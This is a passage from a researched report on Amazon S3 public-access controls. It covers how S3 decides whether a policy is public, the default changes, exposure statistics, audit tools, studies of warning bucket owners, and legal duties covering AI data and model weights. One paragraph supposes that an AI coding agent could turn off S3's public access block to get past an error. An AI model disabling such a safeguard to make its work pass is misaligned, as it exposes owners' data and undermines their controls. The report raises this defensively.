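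The switches leave old permissions in place, so those permissions work again as soon as somebody turns the switches off. If Fernwood turns on all four in an emergency and never deletes the policy, a colleague who turns them off two years later to publish a web page will expose the database again. Old ACL entries are harder to spot. According to AWS, a request to read an ACL returns only the permissions S3 is enforcing, so S3Scanner should not report ignored entries while IgnorePublicAcls is on. This spares the owner a false alarm, but it also means the scan won't remind them to delete those entries.

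### Buckets, accounts and organisations

An owner can set the switches on a bucket, on a whole AWS account, or on an access point (a separate named entrance to a bucket, with its own policy). If the settings differ, S3 applies the strictest combination, so a bucket stays closed to the public if all four switches are on for either the bucket or its account.

AWS recommends turning the switches on for the whole account because a bucket's own switches are easier to get around. An engineer who is allowed to edit a bucket's policy could use it to give herself permission to change that bucket's switches, then turn them off and make the bucket public. This wouldn't work if the switches were also on for the account.

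An account-wide block is a problem for a company that hosts a public website from one of its buckets. AWS tells the company to turn off that bucket's switches and warns that it might have to change the account's settings too. Once the account's switches are off, every other bucket depends on its own switches. Older buckets may have none turned on, so any forgotten public policy on them would take effect again. Hosting the website from a separate account is safer.

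Large companies often manage many accounts together through a service called AWS Organizations. They could already prevent people from changing an account's switches, but somebody first had to turn them on in each account. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) announced a single setting that covers every account and applies automatically to new ones.

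The organisation-wide setting turns on all four switches at once. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, the people running an individual account can't override it, and the account's earlier settings return if the organisation removes it. A company can apply it only to chosen accounts, leaving out the one with the website.

### What counts as public

Amazon's rule for ACLs is simple. An ACL is public if it grants any permission to All Users or Authenticated Users.

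Bucket policies are harder to classify because they can contain conditions. S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values of certain kinds, such as a named user, an AWS account, an organisation, a private network or a range of internet addresses. A value containing a wildcard doesn't count as fixed.

Suppose Fernwood wants all its staff to be able to read the files in fernwood-speech. An engineer writes this policy:

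```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": "*",
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::fernwood-speech/*",
"Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-fernwood01"}}
```

Without the last line, this is the policy that exposed the customer database. That version is public because nothing in it limits access to a fixed value, and S3 would reject it if BlockPublicPolicy were on.

The last line admits only users in Fernwood's AWS organisation. The organisation's ID is a fixed value, so the policy is not public and S3 accepts it.

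A policy can have many restrictions and still be public. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* gives the example of a policy that admits only a user named Alice with a "finance" tag. She must belong to some AWS organisation, use two-factor authentication and an encrypted connection, and connect from a particular address inside a private network. A stranger could meet every condition by creating a user called Alice in his own AWS account, adding the tag, and setting up his own organisation and private network.

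Whether a policy is public usually doesn't depend on how many people it admits. A policy limited to one organisation isn't public, even if that organisation has hundreds of thousands of users, because the organisation decides who belongs to it. Nobody controls who is named Alice, so a policy that admits anyone with that name is public.

AWS treats a policy as public if it admits a range of internet addresses broader than "/8" in IPv4, the older address system. A policy that admits a whole /8 range, which contains about 16.8 million addresses, or one in every 256, can still count as non-public. If the range belongs to a big cloud provider, anyone who rents a machine there might be able to read the files.

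A non-public policy can still expose data. If Fernwood mistypes the contractor's account number, for example, it may give a stranger access to the recordings. Block Public Access won't prevent this, because a policy that grants access to one named account doesn't count as public.

### How S3 checks a policy

S3 can't test a policy by trying every possible request, because there are too many. It also can't judge each statement separately. In one of AWS's examples, one statement lets everyone read the files and another denies access to anyone outside a particular organisation. The first statement would make the files public on its own, but the second prevents that.

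Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Block Public Access*, explain how Amazon uses logic to solve this problem. They call a policy "trust safe" if it allows access only to trusted parties. S3 works out whom the owner trusts from the fixed values in the policy. In simplified form, the program then looks for a request *r* that satisfies

allowed(*r*) and not trusted(*r*).

If such a request could exist, the policy is public. If the program proves that none can exist, the policy is trust safe.

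Without the condition in Fernwood's policy, a request for backup.sql from someone who isn't logged in satisfies the formula. With the condition, the policy allows only requests from organisation o-fernwood01, which is trusted. To satisfy the formula, a request would then have to come from both inside and outside the organisation, which is impossible.

Amazon can give such formulas to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. This can be slow, and S3 handles millions of requests a second. Bouchet and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Amazon's system therefore first reduces the policy to a much smaller one that covers only untrusted access. It can then usually settle the question from the form of the remaining rules, without the solver. In 2020 the system was checking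 millions of policies a day.

Address ranges complicate this because solvers aren't designed to count. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to express the limit on addresses as a formula an ordinary solver can handle. The approach took less than three seconds for 99.999% of the policies tested.

This is much more reliable than asking an engineer to find loopholes by reading a policy. But the program can prove only that a policy meets Amazon's definition, not that the owner meant to trust everyone it gives access to.

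### From private to hard to open

New S3 buckets have always been private. Amazon's 2023 change made them harder to open to the public, although people often describe it as the change that made buckets private by default.

| Date | Change | Buckets affected |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Only the owner has access unless the owner grants it to others | All new buckets |
| 2018 | Amazon introduces the four switches | On by default for new buckets made in the web console |
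| 2021 | Amazon lets owners disable ACLs | Off by default for new buckets made in the web console |
| April 2023 | Switches on and ACLs off by default | All new buckets |
| November 2025 | One setting can block public access across an organisation | Old and new, if the organisation chooses |
| March 2026 | Account-specific names | New buckets, if the owner chooses |

AWS (2023) began applying the new defaults on 5 April 2023 and announced on 28 April that they covered every region.

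Before the switches existed, an owner could open a private bucket in one step by adding a public ACL or policy. TechBeacon lists Viacom, Verizon, Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton and Dow Jones among the companies with exposures in that period. Their buckets would all have started out private, so the default wasn't enough to prevent accidents.

Suppose Fernwood's engineer had written a script in 2022 that created a bucket and attached a public policy. It would have worked then, but today S3 would create the bucket and reject the policy with a 403 error. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that she would first have to remove the block with a separate command, which requires a separate permission. A company can therefore let its engineers edit policies but allow only the security team to remove blocks, though it should also set the switches for the whole account to close the loophole described earlier.

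The error message may be just as useful, because it gives an engineer a reason to check a policy that she didn't realise would make every file public.

Turning ACLs off also prevents programs from making individual files public as they upload them to an otherwise private bucket. An owner could easily miss one public file among millions. With ACLs off, S3 ignores them entirely, so the owner can concentrate on policies.

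AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) says the web console already had both defaults. The 2023 change therefore mattered most for buckets made by scripts, programs and templates, which is probably how large companies create most of theirs. But these tools also make it easiest to automate the extra step of making a bucket public. If a team that needs one public bucket adds that step to its template, every bucket made from the template will be public, and nobody will see an error.

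Amazon S3 has offered account-specific bucket names since 12 March 2026, according to heise's *AWS S3*. AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* gives the example mybucket-123456789012-us-east-1-an, whose ending takes up 26 of the 63 characters allowed. Apart from their names, these buckets work like any others, and their owners can still make them public.

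Besides preventing squatting, the new names help a security team work out which of its accounts owns an open bucket. To move an old bucket to the new kind of name, the owner has to create another bucket, copy the files and update every program that uses the old one. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* says it is safest to keep the old bucket afterwards, even if it is empty, so that nobody else can claim its name.

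### Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face

The other providers also distinguish between storage that is private and storage that is hard to open.

| Service | Default for new storage | Date of the current default | Existing storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | Private, with public access blocked | April 2023 | Unchanged |
| Azure Blob Storage | Private, with anonymous access blocked for the whole storage account | November 2023 | Unchanged |
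| Google Cloud Storage | Private; a stricter rule also blocks public access in newer organisations | May 2024 for the stricter rule | Unchanged |
| Hugging Face models and datasets | Public, unless the user or organisation chooses private | Long-standing | Not applicable |
| Hugging Face storage buckets | Apparently the same as for models and datasets | 2026, when the service began | Not applicable |

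Azure containers were already private by default before November 2023, but new storage accounts let users make them public. New accounts now block this by default. Allowing anonymous access on an account removes the block from all its containers. Each container still stays private until someone makes it public, but a single careless change can then expose it.

Google's equivalent of Amazon's switches is a single setting called public access prevention. An owner can enforce it on a bucket, a project or an organisation, and it overrides existing public permissions and prevents new ones. Google's web console selects it by default for a new bucket. A bucket made by a program follows the setting of its project or organisation, which may be off. Another rule gives some protection to organisations that joined Google Cloud since May 2024 by letting them share resources only with their own members,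 unless an administrator changes it.

Hugging Face's public default suits a site for sharing models, much as Sanity's suited software for publishing web pages. It carries the same risk, because someone uploading a private dataset in a hurry may not notice the visibility setting. A company on a paid plan can change the default to private for its staff. The public default is harder to justify for storage buckets, which Hugging Face offers for working files such as checkpoints, because few teams want to publish those halfway through training.

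### Whether the defaults reduce exposure

The best yearly figures come from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring software. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined thousands of Datadog customers in September 2024 and compared them with the previous year's sample.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets that were effectively public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| S3 buckets covered by Block Public Access | 73% | 79% |
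| Azure containers that were effectively public | 5% | 2.6% |

In Datadog's Amazon figures, the share of buckets covered by the switches rose by six percentage points, but the share open to the public hardly changed. These figures don't support Datadog's conclusion that secure defaults are "extremely powerful".

For example, suppose there were 1,000 buckets in 2023, with 730 covered and 15 public. If owners then created 300 more, almost all of them covered by default, coverage would rise to about 79% without any change to the old buckets. If 1.48% of all 1,300 buckets were public, that would be about 19 buckets. If the original 15 stayed public, four of the 300 new ones would also have to be public, or 1.3%, which is close to the original rate of 1.5%.

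The real numbers of old and new buckets are unknown, so this is only one possibility. Owners may have closed some old buckets while opening more new ones, or Datadog may have gained customers with more websites. But the example shows that a default can cover more buckets without reducing the number of public ones, if most of the buckets it covers would have stayed private anyway.

The new default could still have prevented most accidental exposures. Owners who mean to publish their files will remove the block whatever the default is, so if accidents made up only a small part of the 1.5%, preventing most of them would have had little effect on the total. The figures can't show whether the default did this or almost nothing, because Datadog counts a public bucket of website pictures the same way as one holding a customer database.

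Azure's figure fell more sharply, but Microsoft's new default probably wasn't the only cause. It applied only to new storage accounts and had been in force for about ten months. If no owner had closed an old container and every new one had been private, the number of containers would have had to grow by more than 90% to bring the public share down from 5% to 2.6%. Some owners may have added containers that fast, but it is more likely that many also closed old containers or blocked public access to existing accounts. Datadog's mix of customers may also have been different in the second year.

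Datadog's customers aren't typical either. They pay for monitoring, so they are probably more careful than the average bucket owner, and the sample is unlikely to include small start-ups that have never hired a security engineer.

Many companies can have a public bucket even when only a small share of all buckets are public. Datadog's earlier report, *State of AWS Security*, found that 2% of S3 buckets were public, but 36% of the organisations that used S3 had at least one public bucket. Most of those buckets may have been harmless, but a single bucket can cause a serious leak.

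Later figures are sparse. Datadog said in 2025 that the adoption of public access blocks was "plateauing", as would be expected if the remaining buckets were old ones that nobody was changing. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives no figure for public buckets, but it reports that the share of organisations on AWS with at least one "data perimeter" rose from 40% in 2025 to 55%. A data perimeter is a rule that admits only requests from trusted accounts or networks. Only 2.3% of organisations used organisation-wide service control policies to set one up. Data perimeters aren't the same as Block Public Access, but these figures suggest that companies are slow to adopt central controls even when nearly all of them have the means.

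Many other things could have lowered the figures. Well-publicised leaks may have made owners more careful. Amazon added a "Public" label to its console in 2017 and made one of its permission checks free. More companies now use tools that look for open buckets, and website owners have moved to content delivery networks, which can serve files from a private bucket. Datadog credits both wider awareness and Amazon's new default for the rise in coverage.

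Earlier evidence suggests that a default set only in the web console didn't protect enough buckets. Cable and colleagues found in 2021 that recently updated Amazon buckets were more likely to be vulnerable than old ones, although the console had been turning the switches on since 2018. Owners may have created the vulnerable buckets with scripts or turned the switches off, but the study can't show which. The age comparison also has the weaknesses described above.

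Amazon could run a much better test with its own records. The April 2023 change affected buckets made by scripts but hardly affected buckets made in the console, which already had the new defaults. If the default works, the share of script-made buckets that became public within, say, three months of creation should have fallen after April 2023, while the share of console-made buckets stayed about the same. General awareness of the risk would have affected both groups. To check whether accidental exposures fell, Amazon could count only the public buckets whose owners closed them soon after a warning. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

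Datadog did a similar but less rigorous analysis of a setting that makes it harder to steal credentials from Amazon's virtual machines. In 2024, 42% of machines started in the previous two weeks enforced the setting, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. That gap can't all be due to defaults, but it shows how long old settings last when providers change only the defaults for new machines.

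### Old buckets and easy ways round

The biggest limit of Amazon's 2023 default is that it applies only to new buckets. S3 was already 17 years old, and nothing forces an owner to revisit a bucket from 2015. In September 2024, 21% of the buckets in Datadog's sample still had no public access block. If all the public buckets were among them, about one in 14 of the unblocked buckets was public.

Amazon had good reason not to turn on the switches everywhere, because websites would have lost their pictures overnight and many owners would not have known why. But it could have turned them on for buckets that were already private, and it has since taken a similar approach with another setting. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) describes a new default that disables a little-used form of encryption, in which customers supply their own key with each request. Amazon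 is applying this default to all new buckets, and to existing buckets in accounts that have no files encrypted that way.

It could take the same approach to public access by turning on the switches for every old bucket with no public ACL or policy. Its software can already identify public policies, though checking the ACLs of billions of files would take more work. The change would still break a few programs, such as one that makes a bucket public for an hour each week, so owners would need notice and a way to opt out. But it would protect forgotten buckets from future mistakes, which the present default doesn't.

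People can also turn the block off. In AWS's instructions for hosting a website, the owner does this by clearing one box and saving the change. Someone who gets a 403 error while trying to make an app work may follow the same steps without knowing whether the block caused the error. If the app still doesn't work, they may fix the real fault and forget to turn the block back on.

AI coding agents could make such shortcuts more common. Datadog warns that AI-assisted development is turning familiar misconfigurations into exposures faster, though it gives no figures for buckets. An agent with permission to remove the block could do so in seconds to get past an error. The simplest protection is to withhold that permission from the agent and any program it can control.

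Nor do these defaults stop access through signed links, leaked keys or content stores like Anthropic's, which have defaults of their own.

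## Audits, warnings to owners and legal duties

Owners can audit their storage to find many of the exposures that remain despite private defaults, such as old public buckets and leaked keys. Without audits, they may have to rely on warnings from strangers, which many owners don't act on.

### The steps of an audit

The table lists the steps for a team that keeps most of its files at Amazon.

| Step | Useful tools | What they can miss |
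|---|---|---|
| List every account and bucket | Amazon Macie, invoices | Storage that an employee pays for privately |
| Check the settings from inside | Access Analyzer for S3, YES3 Scanner | Signed links |
| Send requests from outside | S3Scanner, a logged-out browser | Readable files whose names the tester doesn't know |
| Search the files | Macie, S3crets Scanner, TruffleHog | Text inside pictures and recordings |
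| Look for leaked links and keys | TruffleHog | Links in private messages |
| Read the access logs | S3's own logs | Anything that happened before logging began |
| Repeat | AWS Security Hub, Macie | Storage outside Amazon |

The first step in an audit, listing every bucket, is the easiest to underestimate. AWS's *How automated sensitive data discovery works* explains that Macie, a service that looks for sensitive data, keeps an inventory of a customer's buckets. The inventory can include every account in an organisation, but Macie covers only the regions where somebody has turned it on. If Fernwood, the invented start-up, relied on Macie, it would also miss a bucket that an engineer set up in a separate account and charged to expenses. Searching invoices for the names of cloud providers is an effective way to find such accounts, and it also turns up storage at Microsoft, Google and smaller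 providers, which Macie can't inspect.

### Checking access from inside and outside

AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3* describes a free tool that lists the buckets open to the public or to other AWS accounts. For each bucket, it shows what grants the access, such as an access control list or a policy, and whether outsiders can list, read or write the contents or change permissions.

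Access Analyzer can reveal two mistakes that other protections miss. S3Scanner couldn't detect that fernwood-speech was exposed, because the engineer's policy allowed reading but not listing. Access Analyzer would report the bucket as public because it examines the policy itself. If Fernwood mistyped the labelling contractor's account number in a policy, Block Public Access would allow the mistake. Access Analyzer would show the wrong number, but somebody would still have to notice the error.

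When a bucket is public on purpose, the owner can archive the finding to record that somebody has reviewed it. This makes new exposures easier to spot among a long list of website buckets. Because the finding covers only access, it stays archived even if a colleague later puts a backup in a website's bucket.

The owner must create an analyzer in every region where it has buckets. Results take up to 30 minutes to reflect a new policy or ACL, and up to six hours for a change to the account's Block Public Access settings. An engineer who removes public access to a bucket and checks immediately may therefore see an outdated result.

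YES3 Scanner, a free program from Fog Security, checks how a bucket's settings work together. Help Net Security's *YES3 Scanner* (2025) lists ten settings it examines, six of which affect who can access the bucket. These include the bucket's ACL and policy, and the Block Public Access settings on both the bucket and the account. Jason Kao, the company's founder, says other tools raised false alarms and missed real exposures. He has a product to promote, but a tool that checked only the ACL would raise a false alarm over public entries that Block Public Access overrides.

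The other four settings concern encryption and how S3 keeps or deletes files. One of them, versioning, keeps the old copy of a file when somebody overwrites it, so Fernwood could restore the original if a stranger replaced a model in a writable bucket. When Kao described the program in April 2025, it didn't yet check logging or the permissions of individual files.

Sending real requests from outside is also worthwhile, because a settings check covers only the settings it was built to examine. S3Scanner can test whether outsiders can list a bucket's files. Staff can test whether outsiders can read them by requesting a few known files in a logged-out browser, both from the bucket and from any content delivery network in front of it.

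### Searching the files

An audit also has to establish what is in the buckets, since exposed passports matter much more than exposed logos. Each day, Macie groups files that are probably similar, based on details such as their bucket, folder, type and age, and analyses only a sample from each group. It looks for data such as credit card numbers, passport numbers and AWS secret keys. It gives priority to buckets it hasn't analysed yet, so the owner gets a rough picture of the whole account sooner.

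Macie gives each bucket a sensitivity score, which starts at 50 and can go up to 100. A bucket that Macie has no permission to open stays at 50. In that case the score means "not yet analysed" rather than moderate risk, so the owner should check the bucket separately.

According to AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats*, Macie can read CSV, JSON Lines and Parquet files, which are common formats for training data, and can look inside ZIP archives. It skips images, audio and video, and its list of supported formats includes none for model weights. At Fernwood, it could read the transcripts in labels.csv and probably the database backup, which is plain text. It could open clips.zip but would skip the recordings inside, and it would also skip the model.

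The owner therefore learns little from a clean result on a bucket of photographs or voice recordings. Macie also reads only the latest version of each file and skips some storage classes, including S3's cheapest archive, where a team might keep old backups. It does report how many files in each bucket it can't analyse, so the owner can see which buckets to check by hand.

S3crets Scanner looks mainly for passwords and keys. Eilon Harel wrote it after studying an exposure at the games company Sega, according to *The new open-source tool scans public AWS S3 buckets for secrets* (2022), a notice from the Bangladeshi government's incident response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT. The program finds an account's public buckets, downloads their text files and searches them with a version of TruffleHog.

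According to the notice, the program selects only buckets with all four Block Public Access switches off, because their exposure was probably accidental. This reasoning is doubtful, since an owner who follows AWS's instructions for hosting a public website also turns off all four. The program would therefore select many buckets that are public on purpose. It would also miss a bucket with a public policy if the two ACL switches were still on.

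S3cret Scanner checks only files modified in the past day unless the user chooses a longer period, up to a year, according to the program's instructions as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *S3cret Scanner* (2022). This works for a daily check, but a first audit would miss older files. In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) found working secrets in public files that nobody had modified for as long as ten years. The program also looks neglected, since by November 2024 its code had not changed for almost two years.

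TruffleHog is a better choice for a full search because it can scan Amazon and Google buckets directly, according to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog*. It can also search a team's code and build logs for keys and identify the account that a key belongs to, so the owner knows where to revoke it. To find signed links, the team also has to search web pages and internal documents where staff might have pasted them.

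### Reading logs and repeating the audit

If the audit finds an exposure, the owner needs to know whether anyone used it. S3 can log the time, file and visitor's internet address for each request, but only after the owner turns logging on, so a team that waits until it discovers a leak can't recover the earlier requests. Logs show whether a visitor only listed the file names or downloaded the customer database. If there are no logs, it is safest to follow El Yadmani and colleagues' advice and assume that everything in the bucket has leaked.

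An exposed file can also become public again after its owner secures it. El Yadmani and colleagues found that a file in a government organisation's bucket contained AWS credentials that gave access to 230 other buckets. They reported the leak on 15 April 2024, and the owner made the file private the next day. On 22 April it was public again, perhaps because a program had republished it with the wrong permissions. A month later the owner had made it private again but still hadn't revoked the credentials.

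Automatic checks can catch this kind of relapse. AWS Security Hub, which collects security alerts, checks for publicly readable buckets periodically and whenever settings change, and AWS rates this check as critical. Macie also alerts the owner when a bucket becomes public, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Macie?* Neither would have helped Anthropic with its content store or Microsoft with its signed link on Azure, so a team needs to repeat the whole audit from time to time, including the parts it can't automate.

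### Warning the owners of 160 leaked secrets

El Yadmani and colleagues also tested what happens when outsiders warn the owners. They started with GrayhatWarfare's index for 19 January 2024, which listed 453,296 open buckets at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and DigitalOcean. They downloaded about nine million files from 21,756 of these buckets, choosing ten file types that often contain keys, such as scripts and settings files. They then searched these for secrets and tested each match with a harmless login, much as TruffleHog does.

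Researchers found 215 working secrets, including 100 AWS keys, 32 Google service-account keys and six keys for OpenAI's services. Another secret gave control of an organisation's security software, so an intruder could have used it to turn off security alerts.

Such leaks appeared in fewer than 1 in 25,000 of the distinct files. They were far more common in .env files, which hold a program's private settings, where 18 of 4,106 contained secrets. The total is certainly too low, because the researchers looked only for secrets they could test safely and only in those ten file types.

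Finding the owners took a lot of manual work. The researchers looked for names and email addresses in the leaked files, then searched LinkedIn and company websites for someone on the security team. If they found no one in security, they tried the engineers or, at some start-ups, the founder. Addresses in privacy policies worked surprisingly well, as 9 of the 11 organisations they contacted that way fixed the problem.

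The researchers identified the owners of 160 leaks. CSIRT.global, a volunteer-run Dutch non-profit, helped email them from April 2024 and followed up after 30 days if nothing had changed. The figure of 160 refers to leaks, though the paper sometimes treats leaks and organisations as the same thing.

By mid-September, owners had fixed 95 of the leaks (59%) at least partly and done nothing about the other 65. They fixed 54 within about a day of the email and 28 only after 20 days or more. Only 20 organisations replied, so judging the campaign by replies would badly underestimate its effect.

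The study had no comparison group of owners who received no warning. Some warned owners would have fixed their leaks anyway, as the owners of five other leaks did before the researchers could tell them. But it is very unlikely that so many would have acted on the day of the email or the day after without it. The evidence that the emails prompted the fixes is weaker for leaks that owners fixed weeks later.

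The researchers also believe that CSIRT.global's good reputation helped. They point to an earlier study of warnings about privacy settings, in which about 59% of the problems remained, compared with 41% in theirs. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair. An owner may well take a working password more seriously than a privacy setting, whoever reports it. To measure the effect of the sender, they would have had to send similar warnings under different names.

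### Hiding the file but leaving the key

The 59% figure makes the warnings look more successful than they were. The table shows what the owners changed.

| Owner's response | Leaks |
|---|---|
| Revoked the secret and closed the file and the bucket | 19 |
| Revoked the secret and closed the file | 18 |
| Revoked the secret only | 33 |
| Closed the file and the bucket, but left the secret working | 6 |
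| Closed the file, but left the secret working | 19 |
| Nothing | 65 |

Owners revoked only 70 of the 160 secrets, or 44%. In another 25 cases they hid the file, but anyone who had copied the key could still use it, and the files had been public for at least three months when the emails went out. The researchers suggest that some owners didn't revoke keys because they feared breaking programs that depended on them.

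Owners closed the bucket in 25 cases. Many of the other buckets may have been public on purpose and contained a settings file by mistake, in which case the right response would be to remove the file and revoke the key. But in 33 cases the owner revoked the key and left the file in place, which suggests that some owners may not have checked what else in the bucket was public.

The researchers couldn't identify an owner for 50 of the leaks, so they reported these to the cloud providers. Only Amazon had replied by the time they submitted the paper. It acknowledged the report and said customers were responsible for fixing such problems. That is consistent with how Amazon divides responsibility, but Amazon could have forwarded the warning to owners the researchers couldn't reach.

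*Mopping up after leaky buckets* (2024), an account from El Yadmani's employer, Modat, compares the work to "mopping the floor with the faucet running", because new leaks appeared faster than the team could report the old ones. A program can search millions of files, but a person still has to work out whom to email about each secret. Warnings therefore work well for the worst leaks but do little to reduce the number of open buckets.

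### Earlier warnings

Stratosphere reports less success with a much smaller group. In December 2019, Cable and colleagues reported ten buckets whose file names suggested sensitive contents. Four of the six responses came from owners. The other two came from Amazon, which passed on a warning to a travel agency, and a messaging company that said the bucket wasn't its own. Five of the ten buckets were still public when the researchers wrote their paper more than a year later.

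Some owners replied without solving the problem. A property management company said it knew about the exposure but left its bucket open. A careers start-up, whose bucket held customers' CVs, said it had fixed the issue, but it had only turned off public listing. Anyone who knew a file's address could still open it. The best response came from a software conference that had exposed thousands of travel documents. It replied the same day, closed the bucket and searched the rest of its storage for similar mistakes.

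Strangers had also left warning files in thousands of the public buckets that the researchers found. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading files afterwards, from a week to eight years later. Cable and colleagues infer that these owners hadn't noticed the warning. That is probably true of most, although an automatic backup would keep adding files even if somebody had read the warning. A text file among thousands is easy to miss, and an email to the security team is much more likely to be noticed.

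The warning files may still have helped. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to become private or disappear within a month as other public buckets last updated that year. Buckets with older warnings were up to seven times less likely to do so than buckets without one. The researchers conclude that warnings work only in the short term. Alternatively, attentive owners may have closed their buckets soon after the warning, leaving mainly abandoned ones in the older group.

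### Official guidance on AI data

No public authority checks most companies' buckets, and the official texts about AI contain little about them. The most directly relevant is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten general practices, including sorting data by sensitivity, matching access controls and encryption to each category, using checksums to detect tampering, and reassessing the risks regularly.

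The guidance says an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. A company that followed this would protect a chatbot's answers as carefully as users' questions, which is sensible because an answer often repeats what the user typed.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announces a guide that isn't binding, and says only that government agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it. None of the guide's ten practices mentions public buckets or signed links, so a team could follow them closely and still not know which settings to check.

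The advice to encrypt stored data can also mislead owners into thinking a public bucket is safe. S3 has automatically encrypted every new file since January 2023, but it decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it, which in a public bucket means everyone. Encryption does keep strangers out if the owner uses a key from AWS's key management service, because anonymous visitors have no permission to use that key.

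### Rules for the largest AI developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding, but the European Commission says its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the code is voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's enforcement powers begin.

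ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the main duty as "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the buildings and machines that hold them, throughout a model's life. The aim is to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. An appendix calls for a register of the places where a company stores unreleased weights, which is similar to the first step of an audit. Keeping an unreleased model in a public bucket would clearly not meet these requirements.

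The duty protects models but not the people whose records a company stores. It wouldn't apply to a start-up like Fernwood, nor would it apply to a service like 302.ai just because the service passes requests to other companies' models.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum standard for storage, so each company chooses its own measures, but it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow them.

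SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a lab's model from an open bucket and nobody was hurt, the lab wouldn't have to report the theft on that ground. The EU code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

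More detailed US rules may follow. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but it isn't yet known whether they will cover storage. A useful standard would require an inventory of every copy of the weights, including checkpoints and copies held by contractors, so that auditors know which buckets to check.

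### Breach-notification laws

Smaller companies are more likely to come under laws on personal data, which apply whether or not the company works on AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a breach includes unauthorised access to personal data as well as theft. The organisation responsible for the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches.

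A supplier that handles data on another company's behalf must tell that company about a breach. A business may have no other way to learn that its AI chatbot supplier has exposed customers' conversations.

Every US state has its own breach notification law. California's applies when an unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes that one has. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to tell affected California residents. The law covers only a fixed list of details, such as a name together with a passport number or medical information, so an embarrassing chat log with none of those details might not qualify.

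Under California's wording, a company probably doesn't have to tell anyone about an open bucket if its logs show that nobody downloaded the files. If it kept no logs, it can't rule out a theft, but it may decide that it has no reason to believe one happened because it has no direct evidence, so poor logging can make it easier to stay silent. The GDPR partly closes this gap because it also requires security appropriate to the risk. A regulator can penalise a company for leaving personal data in a public bucket without proving that a stranger took it.
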